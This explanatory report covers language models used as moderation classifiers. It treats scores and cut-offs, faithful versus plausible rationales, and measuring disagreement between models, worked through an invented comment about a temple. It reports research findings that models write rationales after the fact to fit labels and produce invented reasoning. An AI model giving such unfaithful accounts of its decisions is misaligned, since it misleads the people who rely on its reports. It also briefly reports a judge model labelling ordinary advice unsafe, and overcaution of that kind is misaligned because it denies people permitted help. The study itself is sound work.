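# Explaining why language models judge the same case differently, and tracing the final decision

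## What counts as a judgement, an explanation and an account

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People increasingly use these models as classifiers. Platforms use them to decide which comments to remove, and AI developers use them to grade other models' answers. Insurers might use them to sort claims, and employers to sort applications. The model receives a case and a rule, and returns a label, usually with a few sentences of reasons. A second model given the same case and rule often returns a different label, with reasons that read just as well.

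Somebody then has to explain the outcome to the person it affects, or check an explanation that somebody else has offered. This is hard partly because "explanation" can mean the reasons a model writes down, whatever actually caused the model's output, or the justification that an organisation owes for acting on that output. These three can be completely different.

### How a language model classifies a case

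A traditional moderation classifier learns to separate safe texts from unsafe ones using thousands of examples that developers have labelled under some policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never sees the policy itself. A language model can read the policy in its prompt, which is the text the model receives, so a platform can change its moderation by editing that text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) also describes this advantage.

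*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation prompt from Meta that joins an instruction, the policy and the content. Besides the post, the sample prompt has room for the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. It then tells the model to work through one policy condition, then another, and then a conclusion. The case the model judges is therefore whatever the people who built the prompt put into it.

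The same goes for the rule. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. OpenAI tuned its gpt-oss-safeguard model to classify text under a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best policy length (a token is a word or a piece of one) and suggests compressing longer policies. A platform that takes this advice has its model apply a shortened version of the policy it publishes for users.

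A judgement is the model's classification of one case, returned as a label, sometimes with a score and a rationale. The fullest output format in OpenAI's guide has a violation flag, a policy category, the numbers of the rules that apply, a confidence level given as a word, and a one-sentence reason.

The score is a number for how strongly the model leans towards the positive label, here "violation". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can read off the probability of the token that stands for "violation" and compare it with a cut-off, τ:

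label = "violation" if P(violation | prompt) ≥ τ, otherwise "no violation"

Liu and colleagues set the cut-off τ using a validation set, a batch of cases whose correct labels they already know. They choose it to meet a target for precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rule) or recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags), or to reflect how much each kind of error matters. The platform removes a post with a score of 0.6 if the cut-off is 0.5 and leaves it up if the cut-off is 0.7. The outcomes differ only because the platform has made a different choice about which errors it would rather make.

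Scores have a trap in them. If the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, and the probability of the final label shoots towards 0 or 1. In symbols, the developer wanted P(y | q), the probability of label y given prompt q, and has instead measured P(y | r, q), where r is the particular piece of reasoning the model happened to write. A score of 0.99 then mostly means that the label agrees with the paragraph above it. The remedy that Liu and colleagues use is to have the model reason several times and average the results:

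P(y | q) = Σᵣ P(y | r, q) · P(r | q)

Suppose three runs out of four end at 0.99 and the fourth ends at 0.02. The average is about 0.75, which is a good deal more informative than any one of the four. The measured benefit was modest: on one of Meta's tasks, recall at 90% precision rose by 0.03 to 0.05, and more than four runs brought little more. (The word "high" in a confidence field is a different thing again. The model generates that word as part of its answer, and nobody has read it off the probabilities.)

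A rationale is the set of reasons stated for a judgement, whether or not they produced it. The model generates a rationale token by token, as it does any other text, and no separate component inspects the model's computation and reports what happened there.

Where the rationale stands in the output matters. In Meta's format the reasoning comes first, so it can at least influence the label. OpenAI's guide recommends asking the model to decide and then justify briefly, and in its sample output the rationale comes after the label. That sentence cannot have helped to produce the label, because the label was already there when the model wrote it. (gpt-oss-safeguard does also write longer reasoning in a separate channel beforehand.)

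Reasoning written before the answer may also fail to show how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text can lay out a valid path to an answer without being the computation the model performed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they were supposed to interpret. Training can make this worse. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for getting the label right, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. They also report that the model increasingly wrote rationales after the fact to fit the correct label, instead of reasoning from the post.

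### Plausible and faithful

Researchers had two words for this problem well before current language models, "plausible" and "faithful", but often ran them together. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took up both terms from earlier work and argued for keeping them strictly apart. An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers. It is faithful if it is true to what determined the model's output. (Other uses exist. Liu and colleagues mean by "faithfulness" how well a model follows its instructions.)

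Suppose a model has picked up a crude habit in training of flagging every text that contains the word "vermin". It flags a post that says the members of some religion are vermin. The sample rationale from OpenAI's guide, "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing", would convince readers and describe the post correctly. But it would be unfaithful as an explanation of the model's decision, because the model would also have flagged a shopkeeper's complaint about rats that used the same word. "The post contains the word vermin" would be a faithful explanation, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason for taking the post down.

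The label in this example is right, but that is separate from whether the explanation is plausible or faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that it depends neither on the model being correct nor on the explanation being faithful. If the model had flagged the shopkeeper, "contains the word vermin" would have been a faithful explanation of a wrong label, and an engineer looking for the fault would want that explanation.

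Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where an explanation full of technical terms may convince a lay reader while a doctor sees flawed reasoning in it. Faithfulness does not depend on the reader, but nobody can judge it just by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation.

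The usefulness of an explanation also doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind to give that judge.

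A self-explanation is an explanation that a model writes of its own judgement. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model produces it by the same process as the prediction, with no access to information about that process, which is a reason to be fairly suspicious of it. Self-explanations are still useful. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's self-explanations helped other models predict how it would behave, and for the best-performing models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This makes them informative but far from a reliable account, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Measuring the degree is hard because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*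 (2026) still describes this measurement as an open problem.

### Who asks, and who has to answer

A stakeholder is anyone with a claim to understand the decision. Different stakeholders want to know different things about the same removed comment.

| Stakeholder | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Why me? | What in this comment led to its removal, and what there is to contest |
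| The reviewer, a human who can confirm or reverse the decision | Is it right? | Whether the rule, read properly, covers this comment |
| The operator, the organisation that runs the system | Does the system work? | How often the decisions are right, over many comments |
| The auditor or regulator | Was the rule followed? | Enough evidence for an outsider to reconstruct what happened |

Papers divide the groups slightly differently but mostly agree on what they want. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) says that people affected by a decision look for recourse or grounds to contest it, while those who make decisions with a system's help need to know how far to trust it. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) adds that affected people may want to know whether the system discriminates against certain groups, while an organisation deploying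 it may want to know whether it saves money. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) says that auditors need to reconstruct what a system did without privileged access to the vendor.

An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. An error rate of 2% may satisfy the operator, but someone whose comment was removed cannot tell from it whether that removal was an error. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) observes that the field designed its explanation methods primarily for data scientists improving their models. People outside the development team therefore often get tools built to answer a different question.

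An account requires more than an explanation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough under this definition, because no one in particular has to examine it.

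### An invented case

An invented platform removes a comment only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. it is aimed at a protected group;
2. it denies that group's humanity or calls for harm.

In this invented example, a user of this platform writes under a local news story: "That lot from the temple on Mill Road are a plague on this town. Clear them out." The platform gives the comment and the rule to three models, which return the following.

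| Model | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Label | Rationale, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Remove | The comment targets worshippers for their religion and likens them to a disease. |
| B | Yes | No | Keep | The target is a religious congregation, but "plague" is an ordinary insult and "clear them out" asks for an empty building. |
| C | No | Yes | Keep | The comment likens people to a disease, but the quarrel is with one crowd of neighbours and not with a religion. |

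All three rationales are plausible, and each label follows from the rule and that model's own answers on the two conditions. Models B and C return the same label but disagree about both conditions. Divergence means that two models given the same case return different labels or, like B and C, give different grounds for the same label. Real models diverge in both ways. Majumdar and colleagues found that when two models' labels differed, the policy rules they cited differed too. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* that models can agree on a label while relying on different words.

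The platform removes the comment. The commenter learns that two of the three models returned "keep" and asks why the platform removed it.

Each rationale gives reasons for a single label, so rereading them will not answer the author's question about what happened between the models' outputs and the removal. Even if all three rationales were perfectly faithful, they would explain only two labels of "keep" and one of "remove". The decision also depended on how the platform used those labels. OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions, and this platform made some such choice when it set up its three models.

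## Measuring how far models disagree on the same case

Three different judgements of one comment may be a fluke, or models A, B and C may disagree on one comment in ten. In the invented case, the platform could find out by giving all three models the same large batch of comments and counting how often they disagree. It has to fix the cases and the prompt first, then run each model several times to see how much its own judgements vary, and only then compare the models with each other. After that, it can look at which groups and which kinds of comment account for the disagreement.

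### Fixing the cases and the prompt

Measured agreement depends heavily on which cases are chosen. When Majumdar and colleagues compared models under Bluesky's policy, pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on safe posts and very closely on random ones, since most random posts are harmless and most models label them that way. Agreement was generally lower on posts that had been moderated or come close to it. A platform that tests on random comments will therefore find high agreement but learn little about how much models agree on the comments people appeal about.

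The prompt has to stay fixed because changing the prompt can change a label about as easily as changing the model can. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or nobody, or ask for more information. For 100 of these disputes, the researchers rearranged the prompt without changing the text of the dispute. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets, changed 22.5%. If two models get their instructions in different ways, nobody can tell how much of their disagreement comes from the models rather than the prompts.

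The list should also include the exact model version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called one model by the alias "jev-latest" in its main runs and did not log which version answered, so the researchers had to run a separate stability study that logged it.

### How much one model varies on its own

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore return "remove" in one run and "keep" in the next for the same case. If each model is run only once, this variation looks the same as a disagreement between models.

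For a single case the two can be separated with a little algebra. Suppose model A returns "remove" with probability p on each run, model B does so with probability q, and the runs are independent. Then:

- two runs of A differ with probability 2p(1 − p)
- two runs of B differ with probability 2q(1 − q)
- a run of A and a run of B differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose models A and B each choose between two verdicts, and A picks the first with probability p and B with probability q. The rate at which they disagree with each other, minus the average rate at which each disagrees with itself across repeated runs, is (p − q)². With invented values of p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, A disagrees with itself 18% of the time and B 32%, an average of 25%. They disagree with each other 74% of the time, so 49 percentage points come from a real difference between the models. With p = q = 0.5, they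 would still disagree half the time, but the measured difference between them would be zero.

Models usually differ more from each other than from themselves across repeated runs. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests at a fairly low temperature, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of disputes, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. Two different models agreed on only 63% to 77%. If anything, this comparison understates the gap, because three runs have more chances to differ than two. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, has a similar result for scores. Three models acted as judges, grading other models' answers, and each ran ten times. The spread between judges was two to four times the spread within one judge.

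When a model judges the same case repeatedly, its verdict tends to change only if the score is close to the cut-off. In the stability study from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, about 3% of verdicts on one set of graded answers changed at least once over five passes, and every change was on a case with an average score within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. Another judge in the same paper was less consistent and repeated only 71 of 82 verdicts. A platform with a limited budget could reasonably use its repeat runs on cases near the cut-off.

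Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging other kinds of instability. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a fifth model rewrite the disputes while keeping the underlying conflict the same. Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the models' ordinary inconsistency of 4% to 13% across repeated runs. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%, and third-person narration had the largest effect of these rewrites, at 27.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten disputes and found the core conflict intact in all of them. The researchers concede, though, that a change of narrator can subtly shift who seems responsible, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. Still, a person's chance of a favourable verdict seems to depend partly on how they tell the story.

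### Comparing two models

Suppose the invented platform now gives 100 comments to models A and B, with these invented results.

| | B removes | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A keeps | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The models agree on 40 + 35 = 75 comments, so the observed agreement is 0.75. Some of that would happen even if the models ignored the comments and removed at random, each at its usual rate. Both would remove a comment with probability 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and both would keep it with probability 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.49. Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the models actually fill:

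κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Researchers often require at least 0.6, and many require 0.8, before they treat two human annotators as interchangeable. These thresholds are conventions and don't follow from the mathematics.

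With 100 comments, the figure is also imprecise. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.68, so the platform couldn't justify claiming much more than "moderate".

In the table, A alone removes 20 of the 25 comments on which the models disagree, and B alone removes 5, so A is stricter. If the two were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand. Kappa barely reflects this difference. If the 25 had split 13 and 12, kappa would have been 0.50, almost the same as before. The off-diagonal counts should therefore always appear next to kappa.

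They also help identify the remedy. If strictness were the only difference, all of B's 45 removals would be among A's 60, and the models would disagree on 15 comments, but they disagree on 25. Raising A's cut-off would make A less strict, but it would not resolve the 5 comments that B removes and A keeps. Somebody has to read those 5, because there the models differ about which comments are bad.

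Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if one label dominates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check whether each of 100 rewritten texts had changed the intended feature. One reviewer answered yes for all 100 and the other for 98. They agreed on 98% of the texts, but kappa was 0, because anyone who always answers yes would agree with the second reviewer 98% of the time. That result doesn't show that the reviewers were unreliable. High raw agreement can be just as misleading. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models agreed on most answers in one category because they labelled nearly all of them "false", but the low kappa showed that they disagreed about which few were "true". Most comments on a moderation platform are harmless, so the platform needs both figures and a direct look at the rare removals.

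For more than two models, researchers commonly use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement and is interpreted much like kappa. Used this way, both measures compare only labels, so models B and C in the invented case would count as agreeing about the Mill Road comment even though they gave different reasons.

### Which groups and which cases

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the largest comparison of moderation systems so far. It used over 1.3 million sentences built from a template that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a phrase, and sometimes an incitement. One phrase called the group "a plague on society", very close to the invented comment about the temple. Every group was paired with the same phrases, so a difference in scores between two groups could come only from the group's name.

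The average score for the hateful sentences ran from 0.943 for Mistral's moderation endpoint (a service that returns scores for a text, without conversation) down to 0.514 for Google's Perspective API. The systems were furthest apart on some of the political groups. These are the average scores for hateful sentences about "woke people":

| System | What it returns | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | Confidence | 0.943 |
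| Mistral Large | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.538 |
| Perspective API | Toxicity score | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.464 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Confidence | 0.417 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.526. It was 0.382 for Christians and about 0.19 for the most severe anti-Black slur. By broad category, the scores varied least for sexual orientation, race and gender, and most for education, class and special interests such as animal rights activism.

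The middle column is a reason for caution, because a confidence of 0.5, a rating of 5 out of 10 and a toxicity score of 0.5 are different quantities. The systems also turn scores into labels differently. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that Mistral's endpoint flags texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags those above 0.40. Part of the 0.526 gap therefore comes from the difference in scales, but the study can't show how much.

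Differences in scale probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Mistral's endpoint gave *positive* sentences about white nationalists a score above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences, while OpenAI's gave the same positive sentences 0.02. It's hard to see how any conversion between the two scales could reconcile those results. Fasching and Lelkes interpret them as a sign that Mistral's system gives great weight to the name of the group and OpenAI's to the sentiment of the sentence.

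The study has other limits as a guide for platforms today. The sentences are synthetic, in English, and lack the context and coded language of real posts. The language models date from 2024. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, so its results are incomplete. The prompt also gave no definition of hate speech, because the researchers wanted to see each model's own. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules raised agreement across most pairs of models, so a platform that supplies a policy should expect less disagreement. However, the disagreement did not depend on the wording of one prompt. When Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, each language model's scores were consistent across prompts, with an alpha above 0.9, but the models still disagreed substantially with each other.

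That is much steadier than the models were in the Reddit experiment, perhaps because a blunt insult leaves less room for interpretation than a quarrel between spouses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast within a single experiment, in which six models judged whether a chatbot's answers were safe. Some answers responded to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. The others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, such as hiring or visa decisions.

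| Answers judged (in English) | Raw agreement on "safe" | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and other overt harm | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

On the advice, 74% agreement was no better than chance because most judges called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated domains. The judges agreed more on visible features, such as whether the answer included an explanation (alpha 0.54 on the same advice). The experiment is small, with 56 queries on overt harm and 300 on advice, and a single model wrote all the answers. It also has no reference labels, so it can't show which judges are right.

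Models hardly disagree on some tasks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven models sorted 1,097 descriptions of biological assays by format, and every pair reached a kappa above 0.9. Recent frontier models also agreed closely when they graded answers about office documents for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026). Even on moral questions, five frontier models reached an alpha of about 0.78 over 100 scenarios in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), although they agreed far more on easy cases than on hard ones. An agreement figure from one task is not a reliable guide to agreement on another.

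Models may disagree because one is stricter throughout or because they differ case by case. Several papers have measured how much each contributes to the variation in scores, with different results. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), constant differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance in the benchmark result at the default setting. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), constant differences between providers accounted for 33.4% of the variance in individual scores, and a residual 32.2% came from particular combinations of model and item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in a set of safety ratings to the judges and another 16.7% to the pairing of judge and item. These papers decompose different quantities, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. A platform would have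 to do the calculation on its own comments. If constant differences dominated, as in *CyclicJudge*, resetting the cut-offs might remove most of the disagreement.

### Error or a contested rule

Kappa does not show whether a disagreement results from an error. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, where platform rules often permit more than one decision on the same post. An agreement score then penalizes defensible decisions and does not distinguish between model error, differences between human moderators, and ambiguity in the policy.

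The clearest evidence that some disagreement is plain error comes from traditional moderation classifiers. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) built classifiers from RoBERTa, a small language model. They trained one classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. For 34.2% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite labels. In a second set of 16 classifiers, the figure was 23.9%.

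Those percentages make disagreement look more common than it is, because the chance of finding at least one model that disagrees rises with the number of models. An average pair in the larger set disagreed on 8.3% of texts. The texts were also deliberately hard. The reference model got only 58% to 68% of them right in three of the four datasets, so many answers were guesses.

But the models also disagreed on texts where the human annotators had been unanimous, and ambiguity is a poor explanation for those cases. When two models give opposite labels to such a text, one of them is wrong by the only standard available, the annotators' label. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that the procedure is unjust even when the coin gives the right answer. They add that the objection would not apply if the conflicting labels came from clear and explainable differences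 in decision-making. Today's prompted models are a different technology, so the 34.2% is not an estimate for them, but the argument does apply to any comment that a model removes in six runs out of ten.

More recent work finds most of the disagreement in ambiguous cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided human coders, and took this as a sign of ambiguity in the text or the instructions. Gomez and colleagues saw the same tendency in their classifiers. The smaller amount of disagreement on clear cases comes from error.

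To find out whether a disagreement comes from a model error or an unclear rule, a platform can have several people label the disputed comments independently, without seeing the models' answers. If the people agree, the platform has a model error to investigate. If they also disagree, the rule probably doesn't settle the case, and replacing the model won't help. Someone should then read the cases, because the human labels can be wrong too. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), a study of whether privacy policies met a data-protection law, the researchers reviewed the answers on which they and a language model differed. They traced four of the differences to their own mistakes. In the rest, the model had either made an error or read the question more strictly or more loosely than they had.

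Models cannot stand in for people when measuring disagreement on a case. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found far more agreement between two models than between two human readers of the same documents. It also found more agreement among models from 2026 than among models from 2024, though the newer models in its sample were mostly large and closed, so the trend may be due to size or vendor. If this holds for moderation, new models could all give the same label to a comment that people would strongly disagree about, and a high kappa among the models would not reveal that disagreement.

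Asking a model how confident it is doesn't reveal disagreement either. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), the tested model's confidence had practically no correlation with how much people disagreed about a comment. Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity worked even less well in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). For a set of policies written to look clear but cause disagreement, or to look ambiguous but cause little, a model's ratings ranked the policies in nearly the opposite order to the disagreement they produced.

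*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* got better results by splitting the moderation question into narrow sub-questions. The spread of the answers had a correlation of 0.60 with human disagreement. The invented platform's rule already has two parts, so human reviewers could say separately whether "that lot from the temple" names a protected group and whether "clear them out" calls for harm. If they disagree on only one of these, the platform knows which part of its rule to rewrite.

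## Obtaining an explanation of one model's classification

In the invented case, model A returned "remove" for the comment about the temple on Mill Road. To try to explain that label, the platform can ask the model for its reasons, look for a change to the comment that would have produced "keep", measure how much each part of the comment contributed to the score, or examine the numbers inside the model while it processes the comment. The choice depends on what the platform wants to know and on its access to the model. A platform that rents a model over the internet can usually only send and receive text, sometimes with probabilities.

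### Asking the model for its reasons

A developer can get a self-explanation with no access beyond the prompt, and the model has to do little more than generate the extra words. The developer can ask for free text, like model A's sentence about likening worshippers to a disease, or for words quoted from the comment. The request can come before the label, after it, or in a separate message later.

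Asking for reasons first can change the label, as it did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit experiment. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*. They gave language models a survey about affordable housing that 843 Americans had already answered. In one part of the study, three open models answered the same questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. The researchers compared 360 answers per model and format on four questions, which asked whether the respondent would support or vote for a development close to home or two miles away.

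| Model | Choices that changed when the explanation came after | Choices that changed when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Both columns compare the answers with those from the choice-only format. Every answer came from a separate run with some randomness, so some of the changes are due to chance. The middle column roughly shows how many, because an explanation can't influence a choice the model has already written (though it could influence later answers in the same run). Chance seems to explain little of the effect for Qwen and Gemma, and perhaps most of it for Phi.

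When the explanation came first, two of the models also became less supportive on average. Gemma's answers fell by 0.356 points on a four-point scale of support, and Qwen's by 0.161. Phi's changes nearly cancelled out, with 15.3% of choices becoming less supportive and 14.4% more supportive. If moderation models behave the same way, asking for reasons could make a model stricter or more lenient overall.

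The timing also affected the reasons. Explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 14 to 34 percentage points depending on the model. Cai and colleagues therefore treat the two formats as different measurements. If a platform normally asks for a label alone, but reruns a comment with "explain first" when somebody appeals, the resulting reasons belong to a new judgement, which may have a different label. It's safer to request the rationale in the run that produces the label, and to use the same format for every comment.

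The effect probably depends on the kind of model. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a brief mathematical justification. Conversational models, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning, changed their choices more than reasoning models did. Asking for one sentence moved most conversational models towards the gamble with the higher expected payoff, while asking for mathematics often moved them part of the way back. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were very stable across the three prompts, but two others changed significantly when asked for mathematics.

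Reasoning models may be steadier because they already work through the problem before answering, so one more sentence of explanation adds little. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether asking for reasons before the choice has a different effect from asking for them afterward. The models in the housing experiment were all small conversational ones, and a platform with a large reasoning model may see a smaller effect. The platform can check by running a few hundred comments in both formats, repeating each run to measure the ordinary variation.

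Quoted words are easier to check than free text. A simple program can confirm that each quoted word occurs in the comment, and the platform can delete the words to see whether the label changes. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, tested how well such quotations match the words that people pick. Four open models judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and whether news articles contained particular signs of forced labour. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked it to quote the words that supported its answer. Human annotators had already marked the words that supported the correct label in the same texts.

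On the English film reviews, kappa for agreement between the models' words and the people's words was 0.53 to 0.60 for three models and 0.32 to 0.35 for the fourth. On the news articles, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour. The news task is closer to moderation because the model has to apply a written definition to a long text. The news results are therefore probably the better guide for a platform.

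Brandl and Eberle also hid the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Hiding the words the model quoted lowered the probability about as much as hiding the words chosen by people or by an attribution method that works on the model's internal numbers. They conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification.

The annotators' words did just as well, even though the annotators had never seen these models. A model could therefore get the same score by quoting whatever a person would have quoted, so the test gives no evidence that the models had any special knowledge of their own computation.

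Quotations also tend to be too long. Without a limit, the models quoted about 80% of the words in the film-review sentences, while people had marked about 30%. Setting a maximum number of words brought the models' share down to a level similar to people's, although the models didn't always stay within it. The study also covered only correct answers, so it can't show how good the quotations are when the model has made a mistake, which is when somebody appealing a decision needs them most.

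### Asking what would have changed the label

A counterfactual explanation of model A's label is a changed version of the comment that model A would label "keep". It can help the commenter by showing what they could have written instead. Getting one takes three calls. The model labels the comment, edits it so that the label should change, and labels the edited version in a new conversation, because seeing the original label could bias the second judgement.

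Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested these explanations for two properties. An explanation is valid if the changed version really does receive the other label. It is minimal if it makes the smallest change that is enough to flip the label. If f is the model, z the original case, z′ the proposed change, z\* the closest case with the other label, and d a measure of distance, then:

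- z′ is valid if f(z′) ≠ f(z)
- the excess distance of a valid z′ is d(z, z′) − d(z, z\*), which is zero if z′ is minimal

An explanation can have one property without the other. Model A might rewrite the invented comment as "The people from the temple on Mill Road are wonderful neighbours." That version would surely stay up, but it wouldn't show what was wrong with the original. If model A only replaced "plague" with "scourge", the change would be tiny, but the platform would probably still remove the comment.

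Nobody can find z\* for an ordinary comment, because there are too many possible rewrites to test, so Mayne and colleagues used three small tasks in which every possible case fits in a table. Seven models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. In the income task, the model saw only an age and a level of education, and the researchers asked each model about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. They then knew exactly where each model's label changed, and could measure how far any proposed change was from the smallest one that would change the label.

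They asked for counterfactuals once with no limit on the size of the change and once with an instruction to make it as small as possible.

| Result | No restriction | Smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity on the income task | 97% | 36% |
| Exact minimal change found, average over all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average excess distance for OpenAI's o3, by task | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

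The distances are calculated only for valid explanations and run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance across the whole dataset. Without a restriction, the models usually flipped the label by changing far too much. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, so a house seller or patient who followed the advice would often get the same label.

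Unstable labels don't explain the models' failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid under every wording. Difficulty with the distance measure doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four cases 98% to 100% of the time.

The remaining explanation is that the models didn't predict their own answers. In 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never explicitly tried to predict how it would label the changed case, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were another system. Telling it to predict its own label raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. The models they tested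 date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the tasks were much simpler than moderation.

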